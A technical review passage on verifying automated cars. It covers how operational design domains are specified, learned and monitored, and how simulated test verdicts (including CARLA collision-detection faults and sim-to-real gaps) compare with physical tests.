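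ASAM (2025) released the first full version of such a format, OpenODD 1.0.0, in April 2025. Users can write an ODD as a spreadsheet, in a scenario language or in YAML, a plain-text format for structured data, and translate between them. According to ASAM's earlier concept document, every attribute in the underlying list should have a sharp boundary, but the list itself can never be exhaustive. An ODD can therefore be complete by ASAM's measure and still omit a condition that matters. Andreas Richter, an engineering manager at Volkswagen, told an ASAM seminar in 2026 that the industry does not always distinguish clearly between an ODD, a service area and a scenario, as reported by ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International.

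*VeriODD* (Rafie, Schindler and Rausch, 2025) translates an operational design domain (ODD) from YAML into logical formulas and gives them to a solver, a program that searches for values that make all the formulas true. In one example, a parking assistant works where the parking area is more than 12 m long and on a curve, unless the surface has a puddle or snow and the location is on the shoulder or partly in the lane. For a snow-covered area 13 m long on the shoulder of a curve, the solver finds no solution, so the situation is outside the ODD. The same area with snow would be inside the ODD if it were neither on the shoulder nor partly in the lane, because the exclusion requires both the surface and the location conditions.

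Rafie and colleagues compared the tool's translations with the expected output in 145 tests. They also checked up to 5,000 situations against a small ODD and one with 1,000 variables, and the time grew roughly in proportion to the number of situations. These tests concern the translation and its speed, and somebody still has to measure the conditions. Missing measurements are a particular danger with this encoding because the solver may assign any value to a condition that has none. If the surface sensor failed and left no entry, the solver could set the surface to dry and report that the car was inside its ODD.

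### An ODD for the example car

A small, invented ODD for the example car might look like this:

| Group | Attribute | Inside the ODD |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Road | Asphalt city streets |
| Environmental conditions | Rain | Below 2.5 mm/h, averaged over one minute at the car |
| Environmental conditions | Light | Above 2,000 lux, BSI's threshold for daytime |
| Dynamic elements | Other road users | Cars, cyclists and pedestrians |
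| Dynamic elements | The car's own speed | Up to 50 km/h when dry and 30 km/h in rain |

A tester can turn these bounds into a space of scenarios by treating each numerical attribute as an axis. Each scenario is then a choice of one value on every axis. Because the speed limit depends on the rain, choosing the values independently can produce scenarios outside the ODD. If the tester draws the rainfall at random between 0 and 2.5 mm/h and, separately, the speed between 0 and 50 km/h, about two fifths of the scenarios will combine rain with a speed above 30 km/h, which the ODD excludes.

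ASAM explains that part of an ODD becomes a scenario once somebody specifies what the road users in it do. The table allows other cars but does not limit how hard they brake or how closely they cut in. The tester has to add axes for the starting gap, when the car in front brakes and how hard it brakes, and has to find limits for them elsewhere, such as in the assumptions in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety about the hardest braking to expect. Two testers who use the same ODD but make different assumptions about other drivers will test different ranges of scenarios and may reach different conclusions about the same car.

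ISO recommends testing inside the ODD, across its boundary and outside it. Inside the ODD, the example car must keep its 1.5 m distance. In a boundary scenario, the rain might increase from 2 to 4 mm/h during the run, and the car should respond. Outside the ODD, a parked car in a downpour should not start driving itself. The distance rule cannot be used to judge this last test, because a car that wrongly set off but kept its distance would pass.

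### What a collision in heavy rain means

If the car hits the vehicle in front while rain is falling at 10 mm/h, and the ODD includes such rain, the collision breaches the requirement. Such an ODD would not be unusual. BSI reproduces one from a trial in London's Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park that allowed rain of up to 10 mm/h, though it covered shared spaces rather than public roads.

Under the ODD in the table, the car was already outside its intended conditions when it crashed. An investigator would ask whether it had detected the rain and how it responded. If the rain had exceeded the limit for five minutes and the car drove on, it either failed to detect that it had left its ODD or failed to act on that. If the rain had crossed the limit two seconds before impact, the car had little time to respond, and the makers might have to explain why they had allowed no buffer.

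The makers may also have included rain of 10 mm/h because they believed the detector would work in it. In that case the collision is still a breach, and it is also evidence that they drew the ODD too wide. They can improve the detector or lower the rain limit, but a lower limit applies only to later runs. A verdict has to use the ODD in force at the time of the run, because otherwise the makers could remove a violation from the record just by lowering the limit afterwards.

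The ISO standard's formal scope refers to the conditions in which a system is designed to function, but its introduction describes the operational design domain (ODD) as the conditions in which the system can drive safely. Taken literally, the introduction makes a violation inside the ODD impossible, because any collision would show that the conditions were outside it. The scope's wording avoids this problem because it depends on what the makers intended.

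### Conditions that people name and inputs that cause failures

Rain, light and road type are useful categories for people, but a learned detector receives arrays of numbers and may fail on inputs that no human category distinguishes. Ryan and McDermid's *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, a position paper for the 2024 SAFECOMP conference on computer safety, argues that an ML component has its own operating domain, which differs from the one its designers wrote down.

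They show a picture in which the object detector YOLOv5 labelled street art on a building as a bus. No limit on weather or road type would have excluded that wall. They also cite the fatal 2018 collision in Tempe, Arizona, in which an automated car repeatedly changed its classification of a pedestrian pushing a bicycle and lost information about the pedestrian's path.

Ryan and McDermid, of the University of York, think that tighter ODDs, more edge cases and more training data will at best "plug a few more holes", and may create false confidence. They would still use the human ODD to design the component, but after training, engineers would probe the component to find where it fails and describe those gaps in terms that a safety analysis can use. The engineers would then look for a safeguard elsewhere in the system, and retrain the component only if the risk was severe and no better remedy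 existed. Each retraining may move the gaps, so they might have to repeat the analysis.

The account of the problem is more convincing than the proposed solution. Ryan and McDermid say they are unsure how feasible their approach is. Its hardest step is translating a component's numerical behaviour back into facts about roads and weather. Troubitsyna and colleagues regard the mapping between pixels and concepts such as "vehicle" as an open problem, and this step needs the same mapping in reverse.

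People can understand and use the human ODD in ways they could not with a condition on pixel values. ISO requires an ODD that drivers and dispatchers can understand, and expects that a city council might use one to specify a transport service it wants to buy. Ryan and McDermid keep the human ODD as their starting point, so their dispute with the standards is mainly about where engineers should focus their effort.

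### Separate ODDs for an aircraft and its ML component

As part of an answer, aviation engineers had already proposed giving the component its own ODD. In *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023) start from the conditions in which the whole aircraft must work, described by parameters for the environment, the aircraft's operation and the health of its systems. They assign part of the region these parameters define to each subsystem, then to the group of software and hardware that contains the ML model, and finally to the model itself. At each level they refine the region to account for safety, design choices and physical constraints.

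One example is a flight envelope, the set of altitudes and speeds at which an aircraft may fly. For take-off, the group containing the model has to handle speeds from Mach 0 to 0.4, where Mach 1 is the speed of sound, and altitudes from −1,300 to 15,000 feet. There is too little take-off data from below sea level to train on, so the model's ODD includes only altitudes of 0 feet and above. A take-off at −1,300 feet and Mach 0.4 is therefore inside the group's ODD but outside the model's, and the software around the model must handle it.

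The same example shows how operating a system can reveal a badly defined ODD. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 at take-off. Either the makers meant to exclude these aircraft, or they missed a requirement and should have set the limit at about Mach 0.5.

Kaakai and colleagues also classify data by its position relative to an ODD. Two of their categories make verdicts especially difficult. A "novelty" is a point inside the ODD as written that would be outside if the ODD included a missing parameter. For instance, a low sun straight ahead might blind the example car's camera. The table limits the amount of light but not the sun's position, so a run in such glare counts as inside. An "inlier" is a faulty record that looks normal, for instance because somebody confused feet with metres. It can make a run appear to be inside the ODD when it was not.

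The flight envelope is a hypothetical example that illustrates the scheme but does not test it. People must still choose the parameters. The scheme lets them record that a model covers less than the system around it, but it does not find the inputs on which the model fails.

### Learning the operating conditions from data

Experts may not know how the parameters limit one another, especially where weather is involved. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, derive the ODD from records of past operation instead. Each record is a point $x_i$ whose coordinates are conditions such as altitude and speed. Their method has six steps:

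1. Sort the records into those that belong to the ODD and any that are known to lie outside it. Set some of the inside records aside, and merge duplicates among the rest.
2. Around each remaining record, place a smooth bump that has height 1 at the record and falls towards 0 with distance.
3. Set the width of each bump from the spacing of the data. The greatest width is $\sqrt{\ln N}$ times the median distance between nearest neighbours, where $N$ is the number of records. Isolated records get narrower bumps.
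4. Combine the bumps into one score, called the affinity, for any set of conditions $x$.
5. If a record known to be outside has too high an affinity, shrink the bumps that contribute most until it falls below a chosen limit.
6. Use the records set aside in step 1 to choose a threshold $\zeta$ that wrongly excludes no more than a stated share of genuine conditions, such as 10%. Conditions with an affinity of at least $\zeta$ are inside the ODD.

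The bumps and the affinity are

$$\alpha_i(x)=\exp\!\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}(x-x_i)^{\top}\Sigma_i^{-1}(x-x_i)\right),\qquad \alpha(x)=1-\prod_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(1-\alpha_i(x)\bigr),$$

where the matrix $\Sigma_i$ holds the squared widths. If two records give a point scores of 0.6 and 0.5 and the others give it 0, its affinity is $1-0.4\times 0.5=0.8$. Several nearby records can therefore bring a point inside even if no single one is close enough.

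Christensen and colleagues tested the method on artificial shapes, such as rings and bananas, and on data for preliminary versions of an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The data had 622,110 records for the vertical part of the system and 385,925 for the horizontal part. The researchers already knew the true ODD of each part, so they could check the result on a million new points. More than 99% of the points that the method accepted were inside the ODD. Accepting every point would have been right for 79% of points in the vertical part and 74% in the horizontal part.

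The method also rejected many valid conditions. At the threshold meant to exclude 10% of new conditions from the same source as the records, it accepted only 59% of the points inside the vertical system's true ODD and 46% of those inside the horizontal system's. The recorded flights did not cover large parts of the true ODD.

In one test, the researchers cut a region out of the vertical system's ODD. A convex hull, the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains all the records, wrongly accepted 55% of the points in that region. The new method accepted 4%, and about 0.6% once it had examples from the region marked as outside. On the two-dimensional shapes, several established methods did about as well. The new method's advantage is that the same records produce the same ODD in any order, which makes the result easier to audit. It did badly on a five-dimensional shape with sparse data.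 With the default widths and a fixed threshold of 0.5, the overlap between the learned and true regions was at most 3% of their combined volume, while a narrower setting reached 59%.

A more basic limitation is that the records show where a system has operated, not where it is safe. If the example car had often driven in heavy rain and often braked too late, heavy rain would still be inside its learned ODD unless somebody had marked those drives as outside. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge this and present the result as one piece of evidence in a wider safety case. Their method also does not settle the York argument, because the method's inputs are still named quantities such as altitude, and a camera-based detector can fail for reasons none of these capture.

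### Adding how often each condition occurs

The methods described so far draw a boundary and treat everything inside it alike. A boundary alone cannot give a failure rate, because the rate also depends on how often each condition occurs. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, demonstrates this with an image classifier that is right for 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Its measured accuracy is 94% on a test set of 900 cats and 100 dogs, but 86% on one of 100 cats and 900 dogs. At Germany's actual ratio of about four cats to three dogs, its accuracy is 90.7%.

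The effect can be larger for a car. A car that violates its requirement in 0.1% of dry runs and 10% of rainy ones would have an overall violation rate of about 0.6% in a city where 5% of runs are rainy, and about 3.1% in a city where 30% are. The rate is about five times as high in the second city, even though the car and the bounds of its ODD are the same.

Wiesbrock proposes attaching probabilities to the ODD. An engineer first lists the things that can occur and divides their properties into classes, such as short, medium and long distances. Each combination of classes is an abstract test case. The engineer then estimates how common each class is on its own and describes dependencies as functions, for example that warm weather is more likely in summer. An algorithm combines these into a probability for every combination. Testers draw their cases according to those probabilities, so the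 share of cases that fail estimates the failure rate in actual use.

If a class such as "rain" covers both drizzle, in which the detector works, and heavier rain, in which it fails, the measured failure rate depends on the proportion of each. Wiesbrock therefore recommends dividing each class until the failure rate is likely to be the same throughout it, but admits that this is hardly possible to do systematically with realistic resources. Ryan and McDermid's argument also suggests that dividing classes by named properties won't separate failures that depend on something nobody has named.

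Wiesbrock demonstrates the modelling on automatic train operation, including tracks, signals, weather and road crossings. He cites earlier experiments in which even rough probabilities worked better than weighting all combinations equally. This is evidence that engineers can build such a model and some evidence that it helps, but the probabilities may still be wrong for a particular railway or city.

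Sampling in proportion to frequency also finds rare dangers slowly. A combination with a probability of one in 100,000 would come up about once in 100,000 runs, which would take one machine almost a year at the five minutes per simulation that Sharifi and colleagues needed. Even under the statistical view, a single approach to within 1.5 m inside the ODD shows that the car can violate its requirement, although Wiesbrock reasonably argues that one misclassified image does not show that a classifier is defective.

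### Checking the ODD on the road

An automated car has to compare the conditions around it with its operational design domain (ODD) while it drives. It can measure some conditions with its own sensors and receive others by radio. Conditions tied to a place, such as regional legal limits, can come from a digital map. The NDS Association's *NDS.Live Specification* (2026) describes a map format for this purpose. During trials, a safety operator in the car or a remote dispatcher may check the conditions.

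ISO expects the monitoring to warn of an approaching boundary. The car can then ask a driver to take over, continue with reduced capabilities, or perform a minimal risk manoeuvre, which normally means coming to a safe stop. At 50 km/h a car covers 139 m in ten seconds, so to give a driver ten seconds' notice it must ask at least 139 m before the edge of its mapped area. A shower has no mapped edge, so manufacturers can write a tolerance into the ODD, and ISO gives the example of up to two minutes of heavy rain. With that tolerance, a collision after 90 seconds of heavy rain is inside the ODD and one after three minutes is outside.

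A car can do all this correctly and still receive an image unlike anything in its training data, such as the painted wall. Some systems therefore have an out-of-distribution detector, a second monitor that looks for unfamiliar inputs. Ryan and McDermid caution against assuming that fog or rain will be as difficult for the component as they are for people. They also ask whether a brief lapse matters at all. For the example car, that depends on the gap. A lapse of 1.1 seconds caused a violation from a gap of 12 m but not from 25 m.

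The affinity score of Christensen and colleagues could be used to monitor for unfamiliar conditions. It falls gradually as conditions move away from those in the records, so a car could issue a warning before the score reached the threshold. If the threshold is set so that it may exclude 10% of genuine conditions, up to one check in ten could raise a false alarm, and a car that stopped each time would be useless and possibly dangerous. A lower threshold causes fewer false alarms but lets more unfamiliar conditions through. Christensen and colleagues chose not to use a neural network for this task because it would need its own training, safety evidence and ODD.

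Neither monitor measures the distance to the vehicle in front, so neither an alarm nor its absence shows whether the car met the distance requirement. A formula that combines the ODD condition with this requirement can also miss a violation inside the ODD. For example, $\mathbf{G}(\text{in ODD}) \Rightarrow \mathbf{G}(d \ge 1.5)$ means that if the car stays inside its ODD for the whole run, it must keep its distance for the whole run. If the car comes too close on a dry road after 20 seconds, and heavy rain takes it outside its ODD after 60, the formula counts the run as a pass.

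Moving the condition inside the "always" operator gives $\mathbf{G}(\text{in ODD} \Rightarrow d \ge 1.5)$, which checks each moment separately and catches that violation. However, a collision a tenth of a second after the rain crosses the limit doesn't count as a violation under this formula. Engineers therefore need another requirement for exits, which says that the car must respond within a stated time and keep the required distance until it has stopped or a driver has taken over. A car that keeps driving in heavy rain for ten minutes on an empty road violates this exit requirement even if it never comes close to another vehicle.

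## Running the system in its environment and reaching a verdict

Once engineers have written the requirement and the operational design domain (ODD), they can run the car and check its behavior against both. Most runs take place in simulators, where a crash hurts nobody and the tester can read the true distance between two cars from the software. But if the simulator models the road, the camera or the brakes badly, the verdict may not hold for a physical car.

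### One simulated run, step by step

The earlier example of a 1.1-second detection lapse would run in a simulator as follows:

1. The tester sets the scenario: a dry city street and two cars, 12 m apart, both travelling at 10 m/s. The car in front brakes at 5 m/s² from the start until it stops.
2. The simulator renders the image that the rear car's camera would take from its current position.
3. The rear car's software turns the image into a driving command. During the lapse the command is to hold the speed, and afterwards it is to brake at 5 m/s².
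4. The simulator moves both cars forward by a tenth of a second and adds their new positions and speeds to the trace.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until both cars have stopped. A program then computes the verdict from the trace.

Part of the trace looks like this:

| Time (s) | Front car's speed (m/s) | Rear car's speed (m/s) | Gap (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 12.0 |
| 1.0 | 5 | 10 | 9.5 |
| 1.5 | 2.5 | 8 | 6.8 |
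| 2.0 | 0 | 5.5 | 4.0 |
| 2.5 | 0 | 3 | 1.9 |
| 3.1 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |

The smallest gap was 1.0 m, so the margin was −0.5 m and the car violated its requirement. The gap did not fall below 1.5 m until more than a second and a half after the detector started working again. If the tester had ended the run at 2.5 seconds, the smallest recorded gap would have been 1.9 m and the car would have passed.

Sharifi and colleagues write $u$ for the scenario, $s$ for the system, $m$ for the ML component inside it and $\Pi_{u,s,m}$ for the trace. A function $f$ measures how badly the trace violates a requirement $r$, and the system violates $r$ when

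$$f(r, \Pi_{u,s,m}) > \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small threshold chosen for that requirement. The subscripts are a reminder that the trace depends on all three. If the developers retrain the detector, they have a new $m$, and the old traces no longer describe their car.

Unlike the margin, which is larger for safer runs, $f$ is larger for worse violations. Sharifi and colleagues give the distance to other vehicles as an example of what $f$ might measure, but distance shrinks as the danger grows, so a tester has to reverse its sign first. For the 1.5 m rule, a tester can use $f = 1.5 - \min_t d_t$, where $d_t$ is the gap at step $t$. This is the margin with its sign reversed, and it equals 0.5 in the example. With $\varepsilon = 0$, the two tests give the same verdict. A positive threshold acts as a tolerance. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, for example, a run with a smallest gap of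 1.45 m passes although its margin is −0.05 m.

### What one run establishes

The example run shows that this car, with this detector, can violate the 1.5 m rule in the simulated environment. The street was dry and the speed was 36 km/h, both within the ODD sketched earlier. One such run is enough to show this, provided that the trace is accurate and the scenario could really occur.

A run without a violation shows only that the car met the requirement on that occasion. A car that copes with a hard scenario may still fail an easier one. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, call a car "rational" if it never does this. They also define "determinacy", which means that a car that completes a manoeuvre from some starting state would also complete it from any state along the way. Most of the eight openly available autopilots they tested lacked these properties.

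A car can pass a harder test and fail an easier one because it chooses between different ways of driving. It might wait at a junction when an approaching vehicle is 30 m away, which is safe, but pull out when the vehicle is 40 m away and get hit. A tester who tried only the 30 m case, which looks more dangerous, would record a pass. Li and colleagues conclude that testers cannot currently obtain strong enough guarantees for essential properties of autopilots, and recommend that developers design for rationality and determinacy from the start. Without those properties, testers can infer little from passed tests about the untested scenarios that lie between them.

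Some passes don't show that the system can handle even the scenario it was tested in. Li and colleagues describe a traffic light that is green when the car arrives, so the car drives through without changing speed. This run doesn't show whether the car detected the light. Similarly, if the example car follows another at the same constant speed, it will meet the 1.5 m rule even with its detector switched off. Li and colleagues call such a pass a "false acceptance" and recommend tests that the car can pass only by visibly changing its behavior, such as by slowing for a vehicle that brakes.

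### Where a run can take place

Testers can replace some parts of a simulated run with physical ones. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies of the differences between simulated and physical driving and defines the usual names for these mixtures. In software-in-the-loop testing, the driving software interacts with a simulated world. Hardware-in-the-loop testing adds physical equipment, such as the computer that will be installed in the car. Vehicle-in-the-loop testing uses a physical vehicle that moves in a partly or fully virtual environment.

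| Where the run takes place | What is real | What is modelled |
|---|---|---|
| Software simulation | The driving software | The road, other road users, sensor data, the car's motion and its computer |
| The vehicle's own computer | The driving software and the computer | The road, other road users, sensor data and the car's motion |
| A real vehicle with simulated sensor data | The car's steering, braking and motion | Everything the software receives from the sensors |
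| A real vehicle with virtual objects added to its sensor data (mixed reality) | The car's motion, the surroundings and the sensors | The added objects |
| Test track | The vehicle, its sensors and the road | The behaviour of other road users, which follows a script |
| Public road | Everything | Nothing |

The names of test types don't reliably show what a particular test contained. For example, a 2021 comparison of simulated and physical driving used "hardware-in-the-loop" to mean a complete physical car on a real road. Lambertenghi and colleagues' 2026 review therefore describes each experiment by six parts, any of which can be real or simulated: the road and weather, other road users, sensing, the car's estimate of its own position, its steering and braking, and its computer.

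*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) describes a loop that feeds altered sensor data to a small model car as it moves through an indoor laboratory. Infrared cameras track the car's position 100 times a second and send it to a simulator, which places a virtual car at the same point and renders what its sensors would receive. For mixed reality, the simulator renders only the virtual obstacles, and the software merges them with the real camera image. For the depth sensor, the software compares the real and virtual distances at each pixel and keeps the shorter one, because a nearer object would hide whatever is behind it. The driving software then issues a command, the physical car moves, and the cycle repeats.

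Li and colleagues point out that testers have the most control over a scenario in a simulator and the least on public roads. On a public road, testers cannot make the vehicle in front brake at a chosen moment, and it would be wrong to stage a dangerous scenario among people who had not agreed to take part. Manufacturers usually move from simulation to private tracks and only then to public roads.

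The trace is also less certain in a physical run, because a tester has to measure positions, whereas a simulator stores the exact position of every vehicle. The infrared cameras in the indoor laboratory measured positions with an average error of 0.4 mm. The model car in the 2021 comparison had no such equipment, and the researchers trained a neural network to estimate its position on the track from camera images. The average error was 2.3 cm on a track 52 cm wide, which could reverse a verdict when the margin is small.

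### Faults in the simulator

The 2026 review by Lambertenghi and colleagues describes two kinds of wrong verdict a simulator can produce. It can raise a false alarm by reporting a failure that would not happen with a physical car, which wastes engineers' time. It can also miss a failure that would happen, which creates false confidence and may put a dangerous car on the road.

Some of these errors are ordinary software bugs. Many testers rely on the simulator's built-in collision detector, but *ICSFuzz* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found that CARLA's detector sometimes fails to report a collision. In one example, CARLA reports nothing when the corner of a car hits a bicycle's rear wheel and knocks the bicycle over, although it reports an almost identical crash.

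Fu and colleagues searched for such cases by taking simulated collisions that CARLA did report and changing them slightly, for instance by altering the speed. They recorded a missed collision when the boxes enclosing the two objects overlapped by more than a set amount but CARLA reported no collision. Their method found 10 to 20 times as many missed collisions as an existing testing tool that they had adapted for the purpose, and CARLA's developers confirmed all of them.

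Testers can apply the same remedy to any run by computing the verdict from the recorded positions instead of relying on the simulator's alarm. The 1.5 m rule already works this way. But the boxes only approximate the shapes of objects. The box around a bicycle includes a lot of empty space, so if the required overlap is too small, a near miss will count as a collision.

Other errors come from the way a simulator models vehicles and cameras, and there may be no single bug to fix. Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, ran one lane-keeping system in three simulators on the same 70 m road with three curves. The car stayed in its lane in Udacity but left it in Donkey and BeamNG. Possible reasons include differences in how the simulators model vehicle physics and timing problems between the simulator and the driving software.

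Sorokin and colleagues run each scenario in more than one simulator while they search for failures, and give priority to scenarios in which the simulators agree. They call a failure valid if it occurs in all the simulators compared. On average, 70% of the failures their method found were valid, compared with 47% for a search in a single simulator. An earlier method, which searched in each simulator separately and then combined the results, reached 65%.

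Agreement between simulators is weaker evidence than the word "valid" implies, because no physical car was tested. Requiring agreement is a sensible way to remove false alarms caused by one simulator's quirks, but it also discards any real defect that only one simulator reproduces. It also cannot reveal a defect that every simulator misses for the same reason, for example because they all supply cleaner data than a real sensor would.

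### Violations that no driver could have avoided

Even an accurate simulator will produce misleading verdicts if the tester gives it unreasonable scenarios. Li and colleagues make this criticism of many methods that search for dangerous situations. Such methods may have another car swerve across the road without warning, then count the crash against the car under test even though braking could not have prevented it. Li and colleagues call this a "false rejection". The simulated car can also be unrealistic, for instance if it can accelerate or brake much harder than a real one.

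They recommend checking each scenario against the car's normal capabilities before running it, and keeping only those in which at least one feasible response would succeed. For simple scenarios, a tester can do this with a short calculation. Suppose the example car is travelling at 12 m/s when another car cuts in ahead of it at a steady 4 m/s. If the example car brakes at 8 m/s², the gap will shrink by $8^2/(2 \times 8) = 4$ m before the speeds match. To stay at least 1.5 m away, the example car needs a gap of at least 5.5 m at the cut-in if it reacts instantly, or 9.5 m if it takes 0.5 seconds to react.

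A cut-in at 5 m is impossible to handle by braking, and the tester can exclude it if there is also no room to steer around the other vehicle. A cut-in at 7 m is harder to classify. The car can meet the requirement only if it reacts within about 0.19 seconds, so whether the scenario is fair depends on how quickly an automated car ought to react. That is partly a policy decision, as it is for the braking values in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety.

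It seems better to label unavoidable violations than to delete them. If drivers cut in at 5 m on the streets where the car will operate, people will be in danger even if the car does nothing wrong. The makers might respond by lowering the car's speed in dense traffic, but they will see the need only if the runs remain in the record.

Scoring needs a rule about fault for collisions caused by another road user. *Lao Siji*, a 2026 paper on a driving system built from the open-source software openpilot, describes one such rule in AlpaSim, a simulator that reconstructs real scenes from recorded drives. The paper's scoring gives a run zero if the car is at fault in a collision, leaves the road, or strays 4 m or more sideways from its route. Otherwise, even if the car had a collision that was someone else's fault, the score depends on how far it travels compared with the recorded car.

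The rule about fault matters particularly in AlpaSim because the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements whatever the tested car does. If the tested car stops for a pedestrian and the recorded car did not, the vehicle behind will hit it, though a real driver would have braked. Without the rule, the tester would count this collision against a car that behaved correctly.

In *DriveE2E*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025) also replayed recorded traffic when they rebuilt 800 scenarios in CARLA. They explain that simulated drivers who react can still behave erratically at busy junctions, and that there are no good criteria for judging whether their reactions are realistic. Replaying the recording preserves the original movements, but the recorded drivers were responding to a different car from the one being tested.

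A rule about fault can excuse too much. If it always blames the vehicle behind, it excuses a car that brakes without cause, so the tester needs a separate requirement that limits such braking. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026), a critique of the CARLA benchmark Bench2Drive, raises a related concern about passenger-comfort checks. Researchers have reused these checks in simulators that respond to the car's actions, but have not asked whether the checks still measure what their designers calibrated them to measure.

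### Whether simulated verdicts hold for physical cars

The direct way to check whether failures in simulation match those in the physical world is to run the same tests in both. *Mind the Gap!* (Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, 2021) did this with a 1:16-scale car and a digital twin, a simulator built to copy one particular vehicle and its surroundings. Three neural networks had to keep the car on an 11 m track. The researchers disturbed the camera images with 19 effects, such as blur, fog and noise, each at five strengths, and compared how badly the car failed in each environment. Their severity score accounted for whether the car recovered after leaving the track and how early in the lap it failed.

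The score was the same in both environments for 165 (58%) of the 285 combinations of network, effect and strength. The physical car did worse in 27% and the simulated car did worse in 15%. But the physical car never did worse in the 36 tests of adversarial attacks, which are image changes calculated to mislead a particular network. The simulated car did worse in 44% of those tests. Stocco and colleagues suggest that the natural variation in real images makes such precise changes less effective.

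The simulated passes are the most worrying cases for safety. In 86 tests the simulated car completed its lap without leaving the track, but the physical car left it in 25 of them (29%). Stocco and colleagues found that the network's uncertainty was a useful warning sign. They estimated it by repeating each prediction with random parts of the network switched off. If testers had run physical tests only for the simulated passes with above-median uncertainty, they would have skipped 44 of the 86 tests and still found 21 of the 25 failures.

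Stocco and colleagues trained one set of networks on simulated images for the simulated car and another on real images for the physical one. In the notation of Sharifi and colleagues, $m$ changed along with the environment, so some of the disagreement reflected in these percentages may come from differences in training.

Digital twins are expensive, and a company may take up to five years to develop one. In *Two is Better Than One*, Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues (2023) therefore asked whether two cheaper, general-purpose simulators, which they called "digital siblings", could together do the same job. They grouped test roads by features such as the number and sharpness of the curves, and multiplied the two simulators' failure probabilities for each group. If one simulator produced no failures in a group, the combined probability was zero, even if the other did.

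In one group, with three curves of a certain sharpness, the car failed in Udacity but never in BeamNG or the digital twin, so multiplying the probabilities removed a false alarm. Across three networks, each trained in two ways, the pair of simulators predicted the digital twin's failures better than either simulator alone in four of six cases. When Biagiola and colleagues measured driving quality instead of failures, BeamNG alone correlated better with the digital twin than the pair did. They judged every prediction against the digital twin, not a physical car. *Mind the Gap!* had shown that a digital twin's results can differ from the physical car's, so this experiment shows only that the two simulators can approximate a third.

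The 2025 experiments in the indoor laboratory come closer to explaining why verdicts differ. The model car had to stay on a track and avoid obstacles, using one of two driving systems. In the end-to-end system, a single neural network turned camera images into driving commands. The modular system used separate software to find obstacles in depth-sensor data, plan a path and follow it. Both systems passed every run on an easy course, in every kind of test. The table gives the number of failed runs on a harder course, with one obstacle on a bend and another just after it, and in a second, unfamiliar room.

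| System and setting | Physical car and sensors | Software simulation | Physical car, simulated sensor data | Physical car, mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, harder course | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, harder course | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| End-to-end, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 |
| Modular, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 0 of 3 |

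On the harder course, software simulation gave a false alarm in every run of the end-to-end system and missed every failure of the modular one. In the unfamiliar room, simulation missed all three of the end-to-end system's failures. A tester therefore could not have corrected the simulated results by assuming that the simulator was always too strict or always too lenient, even for a single driving system.

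The main cause seems to have been the sensor data. The simulated car also moved differently from the physical one, making left turns with a radius about 45% too small. Using a physical car with simulated sensor data removed that error, but still gave the wrong verdict for the end-to-end system in all five runs. In a test on the harder course, the researchers bypassed the modular system's obstacle detection and gave the planner the true obstacle positions. The physical car then passed all eight runs. Its planner and controller were therefore adequate, and the simulator's idealised depth data had hidden a weakness in its perception.

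Mixed reality matched the physical results in every row, which suggests that testers should keep real sensor data wherever they can. The evidence is still limited because it comes from a small car in two rooms, with three to eight runs per setting, and the virtual objects were simple obstacles. A virtual pedestrian in heavy rain would be much harder to blend convincingly into a camera image.

Few researchers have directly compared verdicts from simulated and physical tests. Of the 235 studies in the 2026 review, 107 compare sensor data or the output of perception software, and 96 compare how the car drives. Only 34 report safety outcomes such as collisions, and eight report pass-or-fail results or how often a human had to take over. Lambertenghi and colleagues warn in the review that a smaller difference in images or motion does not by itself show that simulated and physical verdicts agree.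 The laboratory results support this, because the physical car with simulated sensor data moved correctly and still failed for the wrong reasons.

### Simulators built from recordings and learned models

Newer simulators take more of their content from real traffic. For *DriveE2E*, Yu and colleagues selected 800 scenarios from more than 100 hours of video, recorded by cameras mounted high above 15 junctions in Beijing. The cameras captured road users that a car's own sensors would have missed behind other vehicles. The researchers also rebuilt the junctions in CARLA, including buildings, traffic lights and weather.

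This makes the scenarios more believable, which matters when a tester must decide whether a violation could occur in practice. However, CARLA still renders the camera images and calculates how the car moves. The indoor experiments suggest that images are a major source of wrong verdicts, and realistic traffic does not correct the images. AlpaSim addresses them more directly by rendering the reconstructed scene from wherever the tested car goes, even where the recording car never drove.

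Some researchers use simulation mainly to compare systems or conditions. *Fail2Drive* (2026), another CARLA benchmark, pairs each unusual route with a familiar one at the same location with the same traffic. If a car passes the familiar route and fails the unusual one, the deliberate change is a likely cause. *Fail2Drive* explicitly does not claim that its results transfer directly to real-world deployment. Pairing the routes partly avoids this transfer problem, because a simulation error that affects both routes equally does not change the comparison.

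A learned world model is a neural network that generates the next camera images from the current scene and the car's actions, so a driving system can drive through scenes that nobody filmed. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) reports testing six versions of the car maker Xiaomi's driving software in a world model. The researchers compared the results with tests of real vehicles for two kinds of bad driving, hazardous lane changes and slowing down too late. The simulated and real tests ranked the six versions in the same order, with correlations of −0.88 for lane changes and −0.84 for late slowing. The correlations are presumably negative because one test scored good driving and the other counted mistakes.

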